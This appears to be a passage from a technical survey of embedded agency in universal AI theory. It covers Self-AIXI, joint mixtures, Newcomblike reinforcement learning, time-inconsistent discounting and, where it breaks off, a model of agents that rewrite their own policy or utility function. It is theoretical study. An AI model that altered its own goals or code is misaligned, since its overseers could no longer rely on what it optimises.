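The self-model ζ can learn to predict the agent only if the agent's policy is in the class that ζ covers, or if ζ at least dominates that policy. Catt and colleagues assume this condition holds but don't construct a class that satisfies it.

Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a suitable class. Their ζ is the dominant mixture policy from their work on known games, and their ξ is a similar mixture over all environments computable with the same oracle. A program with the oracle can then choose Self-AIXI's actions the same way it finds a best reply to opponents, so the class contains a Self-AIXI policy.

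Wyeth and colleagues also correct a formula in the 2023 paper. The following constructed game illustrates the effect of the correction. In the first step of each round, the agent either plays safe or invests. In the second, it receives a reward of 0.5 if it played safe. If it invested, it can either collect a reward of 1 or take nothing.

Suppose the agent gives 10% probability to the policy "invest, then collect" and 90% to the policy "play safe, but walk away from any investment". If it invests, it can rule out the second policy, so it should expect to collect, and investing is worth 1. One equation in the 2023 paper leaves out this update. With the original probabilities, investing is worth only 0.1, and the agent plays safe.

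Wyeth and colleagues believe that Catt and colleagues did not intend this, because it conflicts with the rest of their paper. It would turn Self-AIXI into a kind of causal decision theorist, an agent that considers only what its action causes. The intended agent is an evidential decision theorist, which also considers what its action reveals, in this case about the agent itself.

### From one good step to a good future

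Catt and colleagues prove that the value of Self-AIXI's policy approaches AIXI's:

V*(ξ | h) − V(π, ξ | h) → 0 in expectation,

where π is Self-AIXI's policy and h is the history it produces in any environment of the class. Besides a grain of truth about itself, the agent has to meet a condition that they call being "sensible off-policy".

The proof uses the self-model's shortfall, V*(ξ | h) − V(ζ, ξ | h), which is the value the agent would lose by behaving as ζ predicts instead of optimally. Since ζ learns to predict the agent's actions, the agent's gain β from choosing the best current action instead of following ζ eventually becomes almost zero. The current shortfall is at most β plus γ times the shortfall at the next step, after whichever action makes it largest.

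The off-policy condition limits this largest shortfall. On average, it may be at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the action the agent really takes, for some α with γ(1 + α) < 1. The average shortfall then stays below

β / (1 − γ(1 + α)).

For example, if γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the shortfall is below about 0.018. It vanishes as β goes to zero.

This theorem compares the two agents by their expected values under ξ. To show that Self-AIXI also gets as much reward as AIXI in the true environment, Catt and colleagues must further assume that Self-AIXI comes to predict correctly what would happen if it followed AIXI's policy, even though all its data come from following its own policy. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in general, so matching it does not guarantee good performance.

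### An agent that never sees itself collect

The investment game shows how the off-policy condition can fail. Suppose the agent knows the rules and has a discount factor of 0.9 per step, or 0.81 per round. Its self-model contains only its actual policy and policies that invest at most once and play safe in all other rounds. Of the weight on policies that first invest in a given round, 30% is on policies that go on to collect.

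Investing therefore has an expected reward of 0.3 in the current round, compared with 0.5 for playing safe. It brings no benefit in later rounds, because the self-model predicts safe play after any investment, so the agent plays safe in every round. If it did invest, it would certainly collect, since 1 is better than nothing. The self-model is wrong about this, but the agent never invests and so never sees the evidence that would correct it.

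The self-model learns to predict correctly that the agent will play safe. The agent cannot gain by changing only its current action and then behaving as predicted. Yet it earns 0.5 per round forever, while AIXI would invest, collect and earn 1.

We can check the condition by scaling values so that a reward of x in every round is worth x. After playing safe, the agent receives 0.5 in this round whatever it does next, so the self-model's value falls short of the optimal value only through later rounds, by 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405. After an investment, the optimal value is 1 and the self-model's value is 0.19 × 0.3 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.462, so the shortfall is 0.538. The condition fails because this is about 1.33 times the shortfall after playing safe, and the factor must be less than 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

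### Whether other evidence could help

The agent might learn about itself from other situations. Suppose the environment occasionally gives it a ready-made investment, which it can collect or leave. The agent collects it, because it always takes the better current action. Whether this changes its decision about investing depends on how its self-model connects the two situations.

Suppose the self-model assigns probability 1/8 to "I always collect" and 7/8 to "I collect 20% of the time", and both hypotheses cover gifts as well as the agent's own investments. The probability of collecting is again 0.3. After the agent collects one gift, the probability of "I always collect" rises to 5/12, and the probability of collecting the next time to about 0.53. Investing now looks better than playing safe, so the agent invests, collects and learns more about itself.

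If the self-model treats the two situations as unrelated, even a thousand gifts won't change its prediction about investments. Some policies computable with a reflective oracle collect every gift but abandon every investment they make. They predict the agent's behaviour with gifts perfectly, so this evidence never counts against them. A prior that favours short programs would probably favour "always collect", because it needs no exception. But as with dogmatic priors, a different choice of universal machine could reverse this.

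Patience can also help. Suppose that, of the policies that invest in a given round, 30% collect and then invest and collect in every later round, while 70% walk away and play safe from then on. Investing is now worth

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.81 × 0.5 ≈ 0.58,

while playing safe in this round is worth at most 0.57. The agent invests because it might turn out to be the sort of agent that keeps collecting, and it then collects.

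### What remains of the convergence theorem

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the off-policy condition holds except for some exotic classes. Wyeth and colleagues call the condition slightly unnatural and point out that nobody had shown that it holds for any pair of policy and environment classes. Meulemans and colleagues later reported a proof that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures. The convergence theorem therefore does not apply in the case that motivated it, although this does not show that Self-AIXI performs badly with such a mixture.

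A second guarantee has a similar gap. If some policies can learn to be optimal in every environment of a class, AIXI can too. Catt and colleagues prove the same for Self-AIXI, provided that its self-model has almost as high a value under ξ as those policies, but they had not found interesting classes that meet all the assumptions. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others.

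Meulemans and colleagues avoid the off-policy condition by bringing back some planning. Their agents look k steps ahead and use the self-model only for later steps. With k = 2, the agent in the investment game would find that it can invest and then collect. It could still fall into a similar trap if the reward required three correct actions in a row. Meulemans and colleagues therefore let k grow over time, and prove that such agents come arbitrarily close to optimal play under their own beliefs. This requires an ever larger search, which Self-AIXI was meant to avoid.

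### One mixture for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about itself and about its environment separately, so it learns nothing about the environment from its own actions. This is a poor fit for an agent that is part of the world, because the same causes may shape both the agent and its surroundings. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct alternative, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if a single program had produced both. The agent plans as AIXI does, but when it considers an action, it also gives more weight to the programs that predicted that action.

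Joint AIXI is not guaranteed to have a grain of truth, because its policy is harder to compute than anything in its mixture. Researchers had generally assumed that such an agent would fail, but had not proved it. Wyeth and Hutter ask what the mixture can learn about the environment in the worst case, when an adversary chooses the actions.

Their example is an environment that returns the agent's latest action as the next percept. Using a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, they show that for some action sequences the joint mixture never learns this rule. Infinitely often, it gives the correct percept a probability below some fixed number less than 1. If that number is 0.9, a hundred such failures reduce the probability of the whole percept sequence to less than 0.003%, and in the limit it falls to zero. Under AIXI's own mixture, the probability of the percept sequence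 never falls below the weight of the copying environment. The action sequences that cause this failure must be uncomputable, since the joint mixture learns every computable sequence.

A small change, normalising the mixture, repairs this example. Because some programs stall, the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol may sum to less than 1. Normalising divides each probability by their sum, so 0.6 and 0.1 become 6/7 and 1/7. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised mixture learns to predict every computable deterministic environment that never ends, whatever actions the adversary chooses. In the copying example, the original mixture must therefore have kept assigning probability to the sequence ending, not to the wrong percept. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but leave the question open.

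They also describe a mixture that first turns each program into an environment and then updates its weight only on the percepts. This mixture dominates AIXI's mixture, so it learns the copying rule even without normalisation.

None of these results settles how joint AIXI itself would behave, because it chooses its own actions and may never choose a sequence that prevents it from learning.

### Agents that include themselves in the universe

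Meulemans and colleagues also use a single mixture for actions and percepts, but they build a hypothesis class that contains the agent's own behaviour. Each hypothesis, which they call a universe, covers the agent's policy and everything the agent interacts with, including other agents. One way to build the class is to give every universe access to a reflective oracle.

The other way uses Meulemans and colleagues' reflective universal inductor, a universal predictor whose hypotheses include every computable universe as well as programs that consult the predictor itself. They prove that such a predictor exists. An agent can use it to predict a universe in which the agent and others base their decisions on the inductor's predictions.

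The single mixture lets an agent treat its own choice as evidence about agents like itself. The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that care only about the current round. If both cooperate, each gets a reward of 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agents don't know at first that they are identical. Each assigns some probability to facing a copy of itself, and otherwise assumes its opponent's policy was drawn independently from the same prior.

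Against a copy, cooperating yields 2 instead of 1, because the copy will do the same. Against an independent opponent, cooperating yields 1 less than defecting, whatever the opponent does. The agent therefore cooperates if the probability of facing a copy is above 1/2.

Suppose each agent initially assigns a 10% probability to the other being a copy of itself. Suppose also that a policy drawn from the prior has probability 1/2 of defecting in the first round, 1/4 of defecting in both of the first two, 1/8 in all of the first three and 1/16 in all of the first four. Both agents start by defecting. A copy would always match the agent's own action, so each match is evidence of a copy. The probability of a copy rises to about 47% after three rounds of mutual defection and about 64% after four. From then on, both agents cooperate. If the prior gave a total probability above 1/9 to policies that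 always defect, the evidence would never be strong enough, and the agents would always defect.

Linked beliefs can also speed up learning. Suppose a policy has a prior probability of 1/1000. If there is a 10% chance that the other agent is a copy, the universe in which both agents follow this policy has a prior probability of about 1/10,000. If the agent treated the two policies as independent, the probability would be 1/1,000,000. The standard bound on the total prediction error is the negative logarithm of this probability, so linking the policies lowers the bound from about 20 bits to about 13. These are upper bounds, so the actual errors may differ by less. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior creates such links naturally, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

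### What these agents converge to

Cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, because each player could gain by defecting if the other's action stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define two new kinds of equilibrium.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal under its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict actual play. The beliefs may link the agents' actions, as in "if I defected, the other would too". In an embedded equilibrium, all agents evaluate deviations with the same assumptions about how their policies are linked. Mutual cooperation between copies can satisfy both definitions. Since neither copy ever defects, they never observe what would happen if one did.

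The convergence theorems require each agent's mixture to contain a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent itself, and to give every finite history positive probability. In repeated games with known payoffs where the agents see every action, play then comes close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If all the agents also start with the same mixture, play comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. If the agents consider their own policies unrelated to those of others, the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

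Meulemans and colleagues prove that when the game is unknown, any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of dogmatic beliefs. Reaching such an equilibrium therefore shows very little about how good the policies are.

In this setting, an agent can cooperate with its copy without a model of itself. An ordinary Bayesian agent that doesn't know the rules may believe that the environment copies its action. It then cooperates because it thinks this causes the other player to cooperate. The belief is false, but if both agents cooperate, nothing they observe contradicts it. Meulemans and colleagues suggest correcting false beliefs about untried actions by adapting methods such as Thompson sampling to agents whose beliefs about themselves and the world are linked.

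## Learning when rewards depend on the agent's own policy

In the environments considered so far, the response to an action may depend on the whole history, but not on the policy behind the action. This changes if the environment contains someone who can predict the agent. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. If other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, careful driving may be the better choice. But once people know that such cars are always careful, they start cutting them off, and careful driving becomes slower and loses some of its safety benefit.

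Bell and colleagues model such cases as Newcomblike decision processes. These are Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, except that the next state and the reward may also depend on the agent's action probabilities. Unlike the players in a game, the other drivers don't have to respond rationally.

### Newcomb's problem

The model takes its name from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor who knows the agent's policy has already either put $1,000,000 in the opaque box or left it empty. Suppose an agent that takes only the opaque box with probability p finds the million there with probability p.

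| p | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 500,500 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Whatever the probability p that the policy takes only one box, taking both is worth $1,000 more. But the value of the policy, 1,000 + 999,000p dollars, is highest at p = 1. A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given that the agent is following that policy. Any policy with p above 0 sometimes takes one box, which is the worse action, so only p = 0 is ratifiable, and it earns $1,000.

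The conflict arises because the predictor responds to the policy. If it instead predicted the actual choice with 99% accuracy, taking one box would yield $990,000 on average and taking both would yield $11,000. A learner that compared average rewards would then take one box. Bell and colleagues consider a predictor that responds to the policy more realistic for AI systems, which can choose pseudo-randomly while their source code reveals the probabilities.

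### Where value-based learners can settle

A value-based learner estimates the future reward from each action in each state and favours the actions with the highest estimates. Bell and colleagues assume that the learner is greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability of it taking an action that looks clearly worse than the best one tends to zero. They also assume that its estimates are accurate in the limit, meaning that if its policy converges, the estimates converge to the true values under the final policy. Q-learning and similar methods meet the accuracy condition if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and it reduces its learning rate suitably.

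Under these assumptions, a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the probability p of taking one box converged to 0.9. The estimates would converge to 900,000 for one box and 901,000 for both, so taking both would eventually always have the higher estimate. The learner would then take one box less and less often, which contradicts convergence to 0.9.

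A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Always taking one box meets this condition, because the learner never discovers that taking both would have paid more. The optimal policy can fail even this condition. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, an agent that takes action α with probability p receives 1 − 100(p − 1/2)² for α and exactly 1 less for β. The optimal policy has p = 0.505 and an expected reward of about 0.5. It fails because it takes both actions and α is always better. Only the deterministic policies meet the condition, and they receive −24 for always taking α and −25 for always taking β.

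A ratifiable policy exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy. Holding the environment's response to a policy π fixed gives an ordinary Markov decision process, which has optimal policies. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that some π is optimal for the process it produces. Continuity is plausible if the predictor estimates the agent's probabilities by sampling. Without continuity, a ratifiable policy may not exist. For example, an agent might be trying to avoid a pursuer that goes to whichever of two places the agent is more likely to choose, and to the first in a tie. Wherever the pursuer goes, the agent would do better by always choosing the other place, but then the pursuer would go there instead.

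A ratifiable policy can be optimal. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy and responds optimally, the optimal policy is to choose uniformly at random, and this is also the only ratifiable policy. A problem can also have several ratifiable policies with different values. Suppose that the agent and a partner with the same policy each earn 2 if both choose α, 1 if both choose β and nothing otherwise. Always choosing α, always choosing β and choosing α with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, with values of 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively.

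The same gap appears in performative reinforcement learning, which studies how deploying a policy changes the environment. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it produces. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that existing methods, which repeatedly retrain the policy on the environment it produces, aim only for stable policies, which may be suboptimal. Even reaching a stable policy requires strong limits on how sensitively the environment reacts. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a mixture of policies can converge to a local form of stability without such limits.

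### Learners that never settle

A learner may fail to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The agent gets a reward of 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. If it chooses Damascus with probability p, the expected reward is 10(1 − p) for Damascus and 10p for Aleppo, so only p = 1/2 is ratifiable. This policy is also optimal, with an expected reward of 5.

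An ε-greedy learner takes the action that looks best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise explores, with ε shrinking over time. It never chooses between the two cities with equal probability, so its policy cannot converge. Even if it spends half its time in each city in the long run, Death always knows which one it currently favours, so with ε = 0.01 it earns only about 0.2 per round.

A softmax learner changes its probabilities more gradually. It takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and T is a temperature that falls towards zero. At T = 0.1, a difference of 0.07 between two estimates makes one action twice as likely as the other. Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on a version of Death in Damascus where the optimal policy chooses Aleppo two thirds of the time. The learners reliably found this policy if the temperature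 fell slowly enough.

Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to defeat softmax learners too. It has three actions, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. If all three are at least 1/4, the expected reward of action i is

pᵢ₊₁ + 4 · 13³ · pᵢ · (p₁ − 1/4)(p₂ − 1/4)(p₃ − 1/4),

where action 1 follows action 3. Otherwise it is just pᵢ₊₁. Choosing each action a third of the time is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the optimal one, with a value of about 2.03.

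If the learner's probabilities drift slightly, to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the expected rewards become about 2.051, 2.000 and 2.010. The first action looks best because it has become more likely, so the learner takes it even more often and moves further from the ratifiable policy. Once some probability has fallen below 1/4, each action's reward depends only on how likely the next action is, so a learner that favours action 1 does best to switch to action 3, then to action 2, and then back to action 1. Bell and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the policy of a suitable softmax learner never converges. The proof requires random rewards that never leave two estimates exactly equal, and a temperature that falls slowly enough.

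An agent that fails to converge can do better than one that converges. In another example, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same action probabilities, and gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Always playing the same action is optimal, since every round is a draw. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, which is worth −3 and is the worst possible policy. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither softmax learners with slowly falling temperatures nor ε-greedy learners converge in this game. In five test runs with ε = 0.01, the ε-greedy learner kept switching its most likely action, at ever longer intervals. Between switches its policy is worth about −0.09, far more than the ratifiable policy.

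In Newcomb's problem, an ε-greedy learner that estimates each action's value by its average past reward can take one box in nearly every round without its policy ever converging. While it favours one box, the opaque box usually contains $1,000,000, so occasionally exploring by taking both usually yields $1,001,000, and taking both soon looks better. Once the learner switches, the predictor almost always leaves the opaque box empty, and a single reward of $1,000 lowers the average for taking both enough to make the learner switch back. If the opaque box were always full while the learner favoured one box, it would take 999 exploratory rewards of $1,001,000 to offset one of $1,000. Bell and colleagues' theorems on long-run action frequencies allow this behaviour, but they rule out taking each option in a positive fraction of rounds, because actions that an ε-greedy learner takes that often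 must be equally good when it takes them with near certainty.

### Rewards for what the agent would have done

Bell and colleagues' environments depend on the agent's action probabilities in each state. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) introduces extended environments, which can run a copy of the agent on any history, including one that could never occur.

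Two agents can behave identically in every ordinary environment and still earn different rewards in an extended one. Suppose both agents always take α but would act differently after a history in which they had taken β. That history never occurs, so no ordinary environment can distinguish the agents. An extended environment can simulate how each agent would act after that history and reward only one of them.

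In one example from Alexander and colleagues, the agent visits a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. If there is a button, the agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. In a room without a button, the agent gets −1 if it would have pushed a button and 1 if it would not have. An agent that pushes with probability p therefore averages 0.5 − p per room, so it should never push, even though pushing a button always gives a higher immediate reward than leaving it alone. They ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps.

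| Algorithm | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| DQN | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| PPO | −0.242 |

The first three did almost as badly as an agent that always pushes. Even PPO did worse than an agent that pushes half the time, which would average 0.

Alexander and colleagues also suggest a modification they call a reality check. The modified agent checks whether it would have taken every action in its history. If not, it repeats its first action forever. They prove that, for deterministic agents, the modification makes no difference in ordinary environments, because a real history always passes the check.

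The reality check can help when the environment simulates impossible histories. One extended environment rewards the agent for acting as it would have if all its past rewards had been zero. An ordinary learner would soon have acted differently without rewards, so the simulated history fails the check and the simulated agent keeps repeating its first action. The real agent then only has to learn to take that action. Alexander and colleagues combined the task of balancing a pole on a cart with this environment and another that simulates the agent with half its learning rate. The reality check significantly improved the performance of both DQN and PPO over 10,000 episodes, repeated with ten random seeds. It wouldn't help with the button, because a room with a button is a possible situation.

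Alexander and colleagues propose measuring self-reflection by an agent's average performance over all suitable extended environments, weighted by simplicity. Like AIXI's prior, this measure depends on the choice of universal machine, which could even determine whether the reality check improves an agent's score.

### A standard that a computable agent can meet

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, begin with a problem in which no deterministic agent can choose optimally while knowing the value of each option. Option 0 always pays 1/2. Option 1 pays 1 if the agent's program chooses option 0 on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew which option it would choose would also know that the other was better. Whichever option it takes, the other would have paid 1/2 more, so its average regret can't go to zero.

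Oesterheld and colleagues therefore judge an agent only by the rewards it actually receives. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

- Its average estimate does not exceed its average reward in the limit.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent follows its recommendation in infinitely many tests, and the total by which the rewards fall short of the promises grows without limit.

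In the problem above, the hypothesis "take option 0 and get 1/2" always holds. The agent can therefore estimate its reward at less than 1/2 only finitely often, and by the first condition its average reward must reach at least 1/2. Option 1 gives no reward whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take option 0 in almost every round.

An auction among the hypotheses produces such an agent. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises or its entire wealth, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance in each round, so it can eventually bid enough to be tested again.

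In Newcomb's problem, dividing all rewards by 1,001,000 keeps them between 0 and 1. Hypothesis A recommends taking one box, with a promised reward of 0.999, and hypothesis B recommends taking both, with a promised reward of 1. When B wins, the predictor foresees it and leaves the opaque box empty, so B pays about 1 and gets back 0.001. When A wins, it gets back what it paid. If B's allowance in round n is 1/(4n), the round number must grow about 54-fold before B can win again, so after winning in round 100 it would next win around round 5,400. The agent therefore learns to take one box. An ε-greedy learner can explore without affecting the prediction, but here the predictor foresees every test of two-boxing.

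The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. If it had the same amount, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. This is the diagonal argument again, but here it doesn't make the standard impossible to meet, because the standard doesn't require the agent to belong to its own class of hypotheses.

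The standard is also much weaker than optimality. It concerns only long-run averages and the reward in the current round. When two such agents play each other, each is guaranteed only its pure-action maxmin. They can converge to any pattern of play that gives each player more than its maxmin, including cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Should the policy or the action be optimal?

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable. The argument for judging the action is that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the agent cannot change what is inside, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. On this view, a rational agent may regret that the predictor expected it to take both boxes, but it should still take both.

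The argument for judging the policy is that agents known to take one box get the million, so someone designing an agent for such an environment would want it to take one box. Oesterheld and colleagues add that an agent judged by its actions can score better by making its alternatives worse. In their variant of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes option 1 with probability p gets 1/4 + p/2 for option 1 and p/4 more for option 2. Always taking option 1 earns 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4, while always taking option 2 earns 1/4 and has no regret. Minimising regret therefore means choosing the policy with the lowest reward.

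An agent can apply the policy standard by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent that chooses the policy with the best worst-case value (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). The agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but so far it handles only problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes.

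The two standards may conflict less if the predictor works by simulating the agent. An agent that can't tell whether it is real or simulated might assign a probability of 1/2 to each. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real agent's box. If it is real, taking one box costs $1,000. Taking one box therefore gains $499,500 on average, so it is the better action even when only its causal effects count. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) studies when such beliefs make every optimal policy ratifiable. A ratifiable policy may still not be optimal, because the paper's condition for ratifiability is roughly that no small shift in the action probabilities would increase the expected reward.

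## Agents whose later selves have other goals or can be rewritten

An agent's later selves normally carry out its plans, because the weight it gives to a reward received on a given date never changes and nothing can alter its policy. If either condition fails, the later self becomes something like another player. It may have different goals, or the agent may have replaced it with a different program.

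### Discounting by delay

Suppose an agent divides each reward by 1 plus the delay in days. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting and often use it to model human choices. The agent can choose a reward of 0.6 on day 5 or 1 on day 7.

| Evaluated on | 0.6 on day 5 | 1 on day 7 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.1 | 0.125 | Wait for 1 |
| Day 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Tie |
| Day 4 | 0.3 | 0.25 | Take 0.6 |
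| Day 5 | 0.6 | 0.33 | Take 0.6 |

On day 0 the agent plans to wait, but on day 5 it takes the 0.6, although it has learned nothing new. Lattimore and Hutter (2014) give the standard treatment for general reinforcement learning in *General Time Consistent Discounting*. They mention a similar reversal in people, many of whom prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks.

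Geometric discounting never causes such a reversal. With discount factor γ, the agent compares 0.6 with γ² regardless of the day. If γ is 0.9, then γ² is 0.81 and the agent always prefers to wait. If γ is 0.7, then γ² is 0.49 and it always prefers the 0.6.

Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. The weights are time consistent if, in every environment, the same policies are optimal by the weights of every time k. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ with

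d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

In other words, the relative weights of any two future dates must never change. This is sufficient because multiplying all the weights by the same number does not affect any choice. It is necessary because if the relative weights of two dates change, the agent's preference between some pair of rewards on those dates will reverse. In the example, day 7 has 3/4 of the weight of day 5 when viewed from day 0, but only 1/3 when viewed from day 5. So if the reward on day 5 is between 1/3 and 3/4, the agent will plan on day 0 to wait for a reward of 1 on day 7, but on day 5 it will take the earlier reward instead.

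If the weights depend only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only consistent kind, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 for continuous time. After one day, delays of 1 and 2 days become delays of 0 and 1, so each weight must be the same fraction of the one before it. Weights that depend on the date can be consistent without being geometric. Examples are a weight of 1/t² for date t, and equal weights up to a fixed date and zero afterwards.

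Even geometric discounting becomes inconsistent if the discount factor changes. An agent with a factor of 0.9 on day 0 and 0.7 on day 5 would also plan to wait but end up taking the 0.6. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies such agents.

### The game against later selves

With inconsistent weights, there may be no policy that is optimal at every time. Waiting is optimal under the weights of day 0, but taking the 0.6 is optimal under those of day 5, and no policy does both. An agent that does what looks best each day may even follow a policy that is bad under the weights of every day.

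Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the agent cares equally about the current step and the next, and not at all about later ones. At step n, it can stop and collect a reward of n/(n + 1), or go on and receive nothing at that step. At step 1, it prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now, so it goes on. At step 2, it prefers 3/4 at the next step to 2/3 now, so it goes on again. The same happens at every later step, so it never receives any reward. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 would stop at step 3 and collect 3/4. Many game-playing programs also look a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter think serious failures are rare there because few games have such a reward structure.

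An agent that knows its preferences will change can try to bind its later self. Lattimore and Hutter compare this to a recovering alcoholic who pours the alcohol away in the morning. In the example with days 5 and 7, the agent on day 0 would give up to 0.025 of immediate reward to make sure it waits.

An agent that cannot commit to its future actions can treat its later selves as opponents. The resulting game has one player for each time step. Each player chooses only the action at its own step and values rewards by that step's weights. A policy is an equilibrium if, after every history, the player whose turn it is cannot gain by changing only its current action.

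Suppose the agent could also take 0.11 on day 0 and end the game. An agent that assumes it will follow its own plan refuses, because it expects 0.125 from waiting. But on day 5 it takes the 0.6, which it valued at only 0.1 on day 0. In equilibrium, the agent foresees this and takes the 0.11.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium policy exists if the sets of possible actions and observations are finite, and if rewards in the far future add almost nothing to the total value. The second condition holds whenever the discount weights have a finite sum. The weights 1/(1 + delay) have an infinite sum, so for them the theorem covers only environments whose expected rewards shrink fast enough.

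For each n, the proof removes all rewards after step n and works backwards from there to find an equilibrium policy. Since there are finitely many choices at each step, infinitely many of these policies share the same choices at the first step, infinitely many of those also share the same choices at the second, and so on. The policy made up of these shared choices is an equilibrium of the original game.

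An equilibrium policy need not be optimal for any fixed set of weights. Suppose the reward on day 5 were 0.3 instead of 0.6. The agent on day 5 would then wait, since 0.3 is less than 0.33, so the agent on day 0 could refuse the 0.11 and get 1 on day 7. To match this behaviour, an agent with fixed weights would have to prefer 0.11 on day 0 to 1 on day 7 when the day-5 reward is 0.6, and prefer the opposite when it is 0.3, which is impossible unless the two options are exactly tied. Lattimore and Hutter use a similar example to prove that the equilibrium policy can differ from every policy that maximises discounted reward.

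There may also be several equilibria. The agent that never stopped has exactly two, stopping at every odd step and stopping at every even step. The odd-step policy earns 1/2 at step 1, and the even-step policy earns 2/3 at step 2. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self should choose the even-step policy, which earns more, by continuing at step 1. But if the second self follows the odd-step policy, it also continues, and the first self gets nothing within the two steps it cares about. So the selves of a single agent can face the same coordination problem as separate agents.

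### Nearly consistent weights

Small inconsistencies do little harm if they don't add up. Lattimore and Hutter measure the harm by the weights of step 1, as the value that the agent loses by planning afresh at every step instead of keeping to its first plan. For every ε ≥ 0, they show that

loss ≤ ε + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ₋₁,

where Δₖ adds up how much the weight of each future date changes between steps k and k + 1, and t is a time after which no policy could earn more than ε by the weights of step 1.

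Rounding errors in the weights therefore cause little loss. The theorem also covers an agent that looks only a limited distance ahead to save computation. If its weights are 0.9ᵗ but it ignores everything more than 50 steps away, each new step makes it count one more distant reward, with a very small weight. The total loss is at most about 0.05, while a reward of 1 at every step would be worth about 9. The bound cannot be improved much in general, because for some weights and environments the loss is almost as large as the sum of the changes.

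### Three ways to value a rewritten self

If an agent with inconsistent weights could edit its own code, it could fix the inconsistency on day 0 by permanently installing that day's weights. But it might also change its goals or damage itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent would do so.

In their model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. A utility function u assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this number is the latest reward. Learning does not count as self-modification, since a policy already specifies how to act after every possible history. The agent can make any modification at any time, and modifications do not directly affect percepts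 or utility.

Let u and π be the agent's current utility function and policy, and let u′ and π′ be those that action a installs. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of calculating the value of a, with expectations over the next percept e:

- Hedonistic: E[u′(hae) + γV(π | hae)]
- Ignorant: E[u(hae) + γV(π | hae)]
- Realistic: E[u(hae) + γV(π′ | hae)]

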